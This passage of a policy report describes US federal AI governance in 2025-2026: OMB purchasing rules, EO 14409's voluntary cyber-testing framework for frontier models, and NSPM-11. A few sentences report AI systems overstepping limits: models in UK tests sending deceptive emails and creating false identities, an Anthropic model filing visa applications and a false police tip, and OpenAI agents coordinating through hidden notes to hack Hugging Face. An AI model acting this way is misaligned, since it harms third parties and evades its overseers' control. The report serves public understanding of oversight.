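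The administration argued that the older rules slowed agencies down. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a widening gap in AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives this some support, having found that AI guidance layered on top of the FAR can be hard for agencies and vendors to follow, particularly on when in a purchase to assess risk. M-25-22 helps a little by telling agencies to make an initial judgement about whether the AI use is high-impact when they define their needs, and to look for new risks before choosing a vendor.

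### The "unbiased AI" rules

Trump added a different kind of purchasing requirement on 23 July 2025. EO 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only large language models developed in accordance with two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory.
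- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The order presents this as a matter of reliability. It cites an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and another that would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other groups. It also says the government should hesitate to regulate private models, and it applies only to what agencies buy. Its only example of a dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which OMB left out when it restated the principle.

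OMB's instructions came on 11 December 2025 in M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must request four things from anyone offering a language model:

1. the acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
2. a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, risks and test scores;
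3. guides or other resources for users; and
4. a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it. The optional items include system prompts (standing instructions to the model), content filters, bias test results, training done outside the United States, and changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, including state and foreign governments. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* suggests that vendors must measure bias, but M-26-04 lets each agency decide whether to ask for the results.

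M-26-04 covers some products that M-25-22 leaves out, because agencies must also request information about language models built into other software. The requirements apply to solicitations and orders issued after 11 December 2025. Agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before exercising an option to extend them. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

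Agencies should make the disclosure terms material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. EO 14319 also requires a term charging the vendor for removing the model after such a termination, once the vendor has had a reasonable time to fix the problem. The General Services Administration's AI clause is meant to put such terms in vendors' contracts.

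The order told OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. OMB exempted them entirely but encouraged agencies to apply the rules to them "to the extent practicable". A military buyer can therefore ask for the same terms, but the vendor can treat them as negotiable.

Merve Hickok (2026) objects in Lawfare that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. The text supports much of this, since all four mandatory items come from the vendor or developer and the memorandum does not require agencies to run their own bias tests. User reports provide some outside evidence, but a user is more likely to notice one strange answer than a slight bias across thousands. Requiring more tests would be difficult because agencies would first have to agree on what counts as a neutral answer to a disputed question.

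### Compliance by 2026

M-26-04 supplemented the April 2025 memoranda but did not replace them. Agencies were still working to meet M-25-21's deadline in April 2026, and NSPM-11 used M-25-21 as its reference point two months later.

The inventories show rapid growth in use. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that reported AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* reports that the government-wide total rose from about 2,133 in 2024 to more than 3,600 in 2025. The later figures are not fully comparable, because OMB created a separate reporting category for widely used commercial tools.

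*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent website, counts 445 high-impact uses among 3,611 in the 2025 data, or about 12 per cent. Roughly 16 per cent of the uses reported in 2024 fell into the older categories, according to FedScoop. The narrower presumption could explain some of the drop, as could a surge in routine uses such as drafting and summarising. For each of the main safeguards, about seven in ten agencies gave no information, according to the website. It cautions that its register is not an audit, and an agency that left a field blank may still have done the work.

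Agencies published these inventories late. FedScoop reports that the administration moved the deadline to 28 January 2026, citing the 43-day government shutdown. OMB had also stopped publishing its inventory instructions, which made it harder for outsiders to judge whether an entry was complete.

The more important deadline was 3 April 2026, when agencies had to have the minimum practices in place or stop using their high-impact AI. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Labor and State departments, NASA, the VA, GSA and the EPA had met the requirements. Others were still finishing or had reclassified some of their uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Around the same time, several agencies edited their AI inventories, in some cases removing the high-impact label and with it the duty to comply. Some of those changes may have been corrections, since agencies were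 applying a new definition.

FedScoop found that most agencies adopted OMB's definition in their 2025 compliance plans but varied in how elaborately they checked uses against it and in how they followed the practices. The National Law Review reports that the National Archives would grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances". OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) required agencies to provide information on the waivers they had granted. M-25-21 does not require OMB to publish a government-wide total, so anyone who wants one has to add up the agencies' separate summaries.

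GAO published its count of AI uses in July 2025, eight months before agencies had to meet the minimum practices, so the count could not measure compliance with them. The evidence from April 2026 is mainly what agencies wrote in their inventories and told reporters.

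## The June 2026 executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity

OMB's rules apply once an agency wants to use or buy AI. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed EO 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which addresses an earlier stage. It invites developers to let the government examine models with strong hacking abilities before anyone else gets them. The order also gives agencies several tasks in defending computer systems.

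### Why Trump signed it

Until then Trump had resisted new rules for AI developers. The law firm Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* attributes the change to new frontier models. Hacking worried officials most, since the order provides only for tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that finds software flaws quickly can help an attacker exploit them or help the software's owner repair them, so it matters who gets the model first.

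*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May and that the White House had already invited leading AI executives. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, and signed it in private twelve days later.

Accounts differ on how much the text changed. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls the final order a scaled-back version of the May draft. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days of early access, not 30. Lennett describes the May draft as nearly identical to the final order. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) says the same, based on a comparison with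 a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both descriptions could be right, because changing 90 days to 30 would cut the government's time by two-thirds but leave almost all of the text unchanged. The 90-day figure may also come from an older version than the one Politico obtained.

### From benchmark to release

The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with five stages.

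1. **Benchmarking.** The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. **Designation.** A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
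3. **Government access.** The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against theft by insiders.
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose partners who will get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.
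5. **Release.** The developer releases the model when it chooses. It does not need the government's approval at any stage.

Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model.

Companies also cannot work out for themselves whether their models are covered. Under EO 14110, a developer could calculate whether a training run would exceed the computing threshold. The new threshold is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The secrecy has some justification, because published tests could reveal which attacks the government fears and let developers train models to score below the threshold. But a small company may not know it has built a covered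 model until it asks.

### When the 30 days run

Many summaries, including Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), place the 30 days before public release. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) refers more loosely to engagement "prior to model release". McDermott instead counts the 30 days back from the date when other partners get access.

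McDermott's reading is correct. The order lets the government have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to share it with "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. The public gets the model after those partners, but the order does not specify how long after.

If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 22 October, the government could have access from 1 September, 51 days before public release, because the order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, the government's access would begin on 22 September, nine days before the partners received the model. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still be within the order.

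### Defending networks

The order's other main provisions concern the systems a capable model might attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the tasks and their deadlines, which were 30 or 60 days after signing.

| Task | Lead | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July 2026 |
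| Prioritise the defence of the Pentagon's systems | Pentagon | 2 July 2026 |
| Issue directives and guidance on civilian systems | CISA | 2 July 2026 |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July 2026 |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | OMB | 2 July 2026 |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August 2026 |
| Develop the benchmark and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August 2026 |

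CISA's main tool is the Binding Operational Directive, a compulsory instruction to civilian federal agencies. Trump told CISA to use these directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian systems and to expand programmes that offer AI-based defensive tools. He also told it to help agencies, state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators obtain those tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators. CISA's directives do not bind these organisations, which are also the least likely to have staff who can use a frontier model safely or install dozens of urgent patches.

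If several companies use capable models to scan the same software, they may report the same flaw many times, report flaws that do not exist, or overwhelm the few people who maintain the code. Trump therefore told the Treasury, NSA and CISA to use the clearinghouse to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, and decide with industry which to fix first. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and infrastructure operators.

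*Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, from the German technology news site Heise, objects that the NSA and its partners would control who knew about the flaws and decide whether and when they were fixed. The concern has some basis, because the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, and an unrepaired flaw can help it do so. The order calls for "remediation" and the distribution of patches, but it sets no deadline for telling a software maker about a flaw and does not forbid the NSA from keeping one secret.

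The order creates no new criminal offences. It tells the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers, or who use AI agents to take data for an unlawful purpose. These laws apply readily to a criminal who uses a model to attack a bank, but they are harder to apply to a developer whose model breaks into another company's system during a test, because the main computer intrusion offences require knowing or intentional conduct.

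### The refusal to create a licence

Trump expressly ruled out using the order's frontier model section to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models, so officials cannot cite that section as authority to delay a release.

The restriction applies only to that section. A separate clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, some of which can keep a model off the market. Forlini reports that the government did this in June, when it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and worked with the company on security before the models became available again.

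### The unpublished framework

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports, citing an official, that the administration finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. The order had called for agencies to design it "with AI developers", but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details when officials presented the framework at the White House on 4 August.

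Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies also attended. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), so attendance is the best public guide to who joined.

The White House chose not to publish the framework, although the order classifies only the benchmarking. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most public knowledge of its contents comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Their accounts, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), include the following points:

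- A covered model is closed, meaning that the developer does not publish its weights. It also has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition.
- Open models are outside the framework, which disclaims any restriction on them after release.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees" have limited access.
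- Several officials take part in the review, with no single office in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, not early versions.

Nolan takes the limit on employees to mean that a developer's own staff might lose some access to their model during the review. That would be a substantial burden for a company that uses its newest model to write code. The reported wording could also refer to government employees.

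Secure storage matters because testing a model's hacking ability can cause real harm. Nolan describes evaluations in July by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, in which two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards.

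The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it after release, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so review before release is more valuable for open models. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models and would have little reason to join an American scheme, but that does not explain leaving out American models. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding open models.

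### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The order does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that was called the AI Safety Institute under Biden. Commerce has only a consulting role in the framework, through NIST, and the NSA director makes the designations. This reverses the arrangement in NSM-25, which made the institute the main contact for developers and gave the NSA a narrower role in classified cyber testing.

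CAISI nevertheless kept its own programme. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newest name, describes it as industry's primary point of contact for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators. These agreements are separate from the August framework, and a developer could use either or both. The centre also leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, so its remit is wider than the order's benchmark. It evaluates foreign and open models too, and in 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

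The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains that the new name follows an order of 29 September in which Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. A more important change came in the autumn, when the centre's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says this raised concerns about the centre's independence. Developers might hesitate to share unflattering results with a technical body if political staff would see them early.

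### Commitments after the framework

On 29 September Trump and six companies announced another voluntary agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX), according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised independent audits and stronger internal controls.

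The agreement had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company then agreed to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. They have no deadline for completing the audits.

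In October the administration went beyond voluntary language. Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, and Philadelphia police said they had received a false murder tip from an Anthropic model. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, responded that all AI companies must immediately disclose such incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the statement, which cites no statute and names no penalty. The demand therefore lacks the legal force of the reporting duty in EO 14110, although a company that wants federal contracts has good reason to comply.

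### Comparison with EO 14110

| | EO 14110 | EO 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every developer above a computing threshold, by law | Developers that choose to |
| What the government learns | Training plans, security measures, who holds the weights, and the company's own test results | How the model performs in the government's own tests |
| When | From the planning of a training run onwards | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model; designation can come earlier |
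| Risks covered | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and loss of human control | Cyber capabilities |
| What follows a bad result | No power to stop release | No power to stop release; officials can share the assessment with the developer and help choose early users |

Biden's officials would have known about more models, and sooner, but they depended on what companies reported. Trump's officials can test a model themselves, which gives them better evidence of what it can do, but they see it only after the developer has spent the money to train it and probably announced a launch date. If they find a serious problem on day 25, the developer has little time to retrain the model.

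Trump's order also provides a defensive response to a bad result, which EO 14110's reporting rule did not. If a model finds flaws in hospital software, the clearinghouse can arrange repairs and trusted partners can install them before the public gets the model.

### Too weak or already too much

Critics who want stronger rules point out that a developer can decline the review. The company with the most worrying model may have the most to lose from one, and any company that waits a month risks letting a competitor launch first. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to governing such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public.

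The order also does little about models that stay inside a company. The access period counts back from release to trusted partners, so a model that the developer only uses internally has no date to count from. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository. The agents later shared partial exploits and divided up the work. If the framework had existed then, OpenAI could have asked the government to assess a model at that stage, but the order would not have required it to.

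Other critics consider the scheme compulsory in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Although the order imposes no duty on developers, a developer that has watched officials use export controls against a competitor may doubt that it can safely refuse a review. The order's undefined terms add to the pressure because a company cannot prove that its model falls outside them.

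Nolan reports that some smaller developers worry customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, although the framework offers none. Companies outside the briefings also cannot tell what joining would involve. Publishing the unclassified terms would largely address these concerns and McGuire's complaint about secrecy without revealing the benchmark, though it would not settle whether review should be compulsory.

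### Bills to make review binding

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It would therefore cover the models that EO 14409 can miss, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

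## The June 2026 national security memorandum (NSPM-11)

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026, three days after signing EO 14409, which deals with AI models that companies have yet to release. The memorandum covers how military and intelligence agencies obtain and use AI. It is much shorter than NSM-25, which it replaced, and much of it consists of instructions to write other documents. Its practical effect therefore depends on what officials produced afterwards, little of which is public.

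### Whom it covers

NSPM-11 applies to the "national security enterprise", which includes the Pentagon, the intelligence community, and any other agency that builds or uses national security systems or has some other "national security role", a term the memorandum does not define. NSM-25 covered agencies outside the intelligence community only when they used AI as a component of a national security system, and it exempted the Executive Office of the President. NSPM-11 has neither limit. It probably covers an office that uses AI on an ordinary unclassified network to enforce sanctions, for example, whereas NSM-25 probably did not.

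The wider definition creates some overlap with OMB's rules. The whole Pentagon is part of the enterprise, so an AI tool in its payroll system could in theory fall under both NSPM-11 and M-25-21. The better reading is that payroll stays under OMB's rules, because NSPM-11's policy section concerns "national security applications" and the governance policy it orders covers only national security systems. The sanctions office is a harder case because its work is a national security application but its network is not a national security system.

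Trump addressed the memorandum to 15 officials. The Secretary of Commerce is not among them, although NSM-25 had given the Commerce Department the main role in testing frontier models.

Like NSM-25, NSPM-11 gives nobody a right to sue, so a traveller whom an agency wrongly flags as a threat cannot rely on it in court. It will affect companies through contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects officials to turn the memorandum's four policy headings into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). A provision on ending contracts with uncooperative companies also covers subcontractors, which can include a model developer whose product reaches the government through a cloud provider.

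NSPM-11 orders a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days, without naming the issues or assigning an author. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, but the White House named one of its subjects, countering adversaries' use of AI, in the public text. The NSPM-11 annex could add limits on AI use or make exceptions to those in the public text. The public text also defines "AI incident response" as the handling of malfunctions, attacks and data loss, but never uses the term again. An unpublished document may use it, or the definition may be left over from an earlier draft.

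### The four pillars

The policy has four headings, which the memorandum calls pillars.

The *adoption* pillar requires agencies to identify missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers to deployment, and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay". The memorandum does not specify which barriers are unnecessary, so officials could cite this pillar to skip an independent evaluation, or cite the third pillar, which requires rigorous testing, to keep it.

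*Adaptation* means taking commercial or open-source products from suppliers "large and small" and fitting them to the task. If security or the mission rules out a commercial product, agencies may customise one or build their own. They should share the results with other agencies where possible. Open-source models are particularly attractive because an agency can run them on its own computers and the developer cannot withdraw them.

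*Assurance* requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change a system that a mission depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models.

*Accountability* contains the memorandum's limits on use. Agencies must not develop or use American AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. All use must respect the Constitution and privacy law, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for ensuring that it does.

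OMB had exempted national security systems from its "unbiased AI" rules. NSPM-11's ban on ideological bias partly closes that gap by applying a similar principle to those systems, but it does not define bias or specify how to test for it. The surveillance ban adds less, because the law already prohibited unlawful surveillance. The word "unauthorized" may extend the ban to surveillance that breaks an agency's internal rules, but the agency can change those rules.

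The privacy group EPIC objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". As EPIC points out, constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens who count as US persons. A presidential memorandum cannot take those protections away, and NSPM-11 requires officials to act consistently with applicable law. The wording could still mislead an analyst who reads the memorandum but not the underlying statutes.

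### What the four properties mean in a test

The memorandum defines each of the four properties in the assurance pillar, the most technical part of the policy. A hypothetical tool that searches satellite images for missile launchers shows how the properties differ.

**Reliability** is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Testers would specify the conditions, such as clear daytime images from one type of satellite, decide what counts as a failure, and run many trials. If the tool makes no errors on 300 independent images, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 1 per cent. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 images without an error.

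**Robustness** is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. Testers would try the tool on scenes with snow, smoke and camouflage, and on images from an unfamiliar sensor. A tool that found 95 per cent of launchers in clear weather and 60 per cent in snow would be reliable within its intended conditions but not robust.

**Steerability** is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. A commander might want the tool to report every possible launcher during a crisis and only the near-certain ones in peacetime. Testers would change the instruction and check that the tool's behaviour changed as instructed and in no other way. But output tests give only indirect evidence of internal behaviour. Examining it directly usually requires access to the model's weights, which a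 vendor may refuse to provide.

**Controllability** is the ability to monitor and correct a system. Testers could introduce a fault without warning and time how long the operators took to notice it and stop the system. If the system processed 1,000 images a minute and the operators took ten minutes, about 10,000 images would need checking again.

The memorandum does not set a minimum standard for any of these four properties. They concern how well a system works and how far people can direct it, not whether its purpose is acceptable, so software for tracking journalists could have all four. Limits on purpose have to come from the accountability pillar and other law.

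### Tasks and deadlines

The tasks with dates fell due 90 or 120 days after signing.

| Task | Who leads | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Pentagon | 3 September 2026 |
| Issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB | 3 September 2026 |
| Issue the classified annex | Not stated | 3 September 2026 |
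| Draw up a computing roadmap, including secure AI facilities and a test range | The president's science adviser and OMB | 3 September 2026 |
| Change purchasing processes to bring in the most advanced models quickly from several vendors | Pentagon, ODNI and agencies with intelligence units | 3 October 2026 |
| Form partnerships with AI companies against theft and distillation | Pentagon, Energy Department, ODNI and NSA | 3 October 2026 |
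| Start joint exchanges of data and models | Pentagon, Energy Department, ODNI and NSA | 3 October 2026 |
| Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management | 3 October 2026 |
| Develop and introduce an AI training curriculum | Pentagon and ODNI | 3 October 2026 |
| Write a risk strategy with baseline AI security practices | Pentagon, ODNI and NSA | 3 October 2026 |
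| Submit standard TEVV methods | NSA, for the Pentagon, and ODNI | 3 October 2026 |

Some published timelines differ from the memorandum's text. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) gives the computing roadmap 120 days and lists contract termination as a 90-day task, but the memorandum gives the roadmap 90 days and sets no deadline for termination.

The purchasing task is meant to close the gap between models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Using several vendors also makes it easier to replace one, but each model needs its own security approval and tests, and prompts or software built for one model may work poorly with another. Shared exchanges could reduce duplication by letting agencies reuse data and models on networks with different levels of classification.

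The partnerships are partly a response to distillation, which Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes as repeatedly querying one AI system to build another that imitates it. The White House accused China in April 2026 of doing this on an "industrial scale". NSM-25 had focused on the theft of model weights and similar technical secrets. Guards and encryption in a data centre do little to stop distillation, because an attacker can open ordinary customer accounts, collect millions of answers and train a new model on them. A company has to recognise suspicious patterns across accounts, and intelligence agencies may be able to help by identifying who is behind them.

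Companies can choose whether to take part. The memorandum suggests that agencies could share threat intelligence, help vet staff, run joint red-team exercises, strengthen data centres, and give AI companies the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive. The NSA takes part through its AI Security Center.

The "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" would consist of experts outside government whom agencies could call on when needed. In *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) regards it as an implicit admission that the government cannot permanently employ all the AI talent a crisis would require. Small Wars Journal expects problems with slow security clearances, intellectual property and private-sector pay. Conflicts of interest are also likely, because many of the best-qualified people work for companies that sell AI to the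 government or compete with those that do.

Other tasks have no deadline. Intelligence agencies must prioritise collecting information on foreign AI, and the State Department must develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. The Energy Department is to develop national security uses through the Genesis Mission, its programme for applying AI to science. Agencies must also use special hiring and pay powers and, as far as funding allows, support research into the four assurance properties.

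### What agencies have delivered

By early December 2026, two months after the later deadline, there was no public sign of the computing roadmap, the risk strategy or the TEVV methods. Nor was there any public confirmation that officials had issued the classified annex, changed their purchasing processes as the memorandum required, or started the reserve, the curriculum or the exchanges.

Agencies may still have met the deadlines. The Office of Personnel Management only had to "initiate efforts" to establish the reserve, which a few internal meetings might satisfy. White House officials review the risk strategy and the TEVV methods before publication. That review has no deadline, and some of the methods may remain classified, so agencies could have submitted both on time without outsiders knowing.

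DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that by late August the NSA had taken a key role in the government's voluntary model-testing programme, although its deputy director would not name the participating companies. That programme, which comes from EO 14409, may give the NSA experience useful for the TEVV methods, but it is not evidence that the agency has finished them.

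In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet on NSPM-11. Small Wars Journal describes an earlier arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic as a forerunner of the new partnerships. Under that arrangement, cleared AI specialists helped to evaluate and harden commercial models. Both efforts began before Trump signed the memorandum, so they show the direction of policy rather than compliance with the memorandum.

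### Comparison with NSM-25

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine listed uses, some of them conditional | General bans on censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance; a duty to obey the law |
| Risky but permitted uses | A definition of high-impact AI, a list of presumed cases and minimum practices | None; left to the new governance policy |
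| Waivers | Excuse an agency from a safeguard | Excuse a company from contract termination |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | AI Safety Institute, NSA and Energy Department | None; EO 14409 separately covers cyber capabilities |
| Tests of whether AI suits a mission | Each agency, under the framework | Each agency, with standard methods from the NSA and ODNI |
| Regular reports | Progress reports, inventories of high-impact uses and waiver totals | None; the governance policy must include reporting requirements |
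| AI talent | Faster hiring, and help for foreign experts to enter the country | Special hiring and pay powers, and the reserve; nothing on immigration |
| Other countries | Joint AI development with allies and a strategy for international rules | A strategy to share intelligence on foreign AI with allies |

The loss of the prohibitions matters most where the conduct they covered is not clearly unlawful. Of the nine items in the White House framework, the three on protected rights and discrimination largely restated existing law. The other six, on subjects such as emotion detection, casualty estimates and nuclear decisions, applied even where no court had found the conduct illegal. The public text of NSPM-11 restates none of them. It mentions "human oversight" only once, in a criticism of foreign competitors for disregarding it.

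A general duty to obey the law covers uses that nobody thought to list, and it does not become outdated when the technology changes. But it requires each agency's lawyers to work out, often in secret, what old statutes mean for new systems, and they may reach different answers. Under a specific ban, an analyst can tell whether a use is prohibited without a legal opinion.

Under the framework, the agency whose software suggests names for a terrorist watchlist had to follow all the minimum practices, including comparing error rates between groups, and list the tool in an annual inventory. Under NSPM-11 alone, the agency has to ensure that the tool is reliable, secure, tested and lawful, and the agency's head is accountable for the result. The agency might still compare error rates between groups as part of a robustness test, but the memorandum does not require this.

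NSPM-11 lets an agency head keep working with a company whose contract the agency would otherwise have to end. The head must personally report the exception to the National Security Advisor and the president's science adviser within 30 days. Both these exceptions and the earlier waivers have a one-year limit, but the earlier waivers relaxed limits on the government's own conduct, while the new ones relax a penalty for a supplier's conduct. NSPM-11 does not require anyone to publish how many exceptions agencies grant.

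Changes in testing are easy to misread because NSM-25 dealt with two separate questions. The first was whether a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a network. The AI Safety Institute led the unclassified tests for this, and other agencies had to send it their results within 30 days. The second was whether a model suited a particular government mission, which NSM-25 explicitly left to the agency that wanted to use the model.

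In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz give separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that Biden's approach sent frontier-model testing through a civilian standards body and that Trump's "brings testing in-house". He is right about tests for dangerous capabilities, where EO 14409 now gives the NSA the leading role, but tests of suitability were already in-house. NSPM-11 adds a common set of methods, so that one agency can more easily rely on another's results.

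NSPM-11 has no equivalent of NSM-25's tests for biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological risks. The Commerce Department's testing centre continues to examine biological and chemical risks under its own agreements with developers. The Energy Department can continue the nuclear tests that NSM-25 ordered, but the public text no longer requires it to run them or to report the results to the president each year.

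NSPM-11 also ended two annual reporting requirements when it rescinded NSM-25. NSM-25 required seven departments and agencies to send the president progress reports for at least five years. It also created a coordination group of chief AI officers, which had to report on how well agencies' AI systems worked together. NSPM-11 directs agency heads to review their guidance annually but does not require anyone to send the results to the White House, Congress or the public.

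### What the repeal left in place

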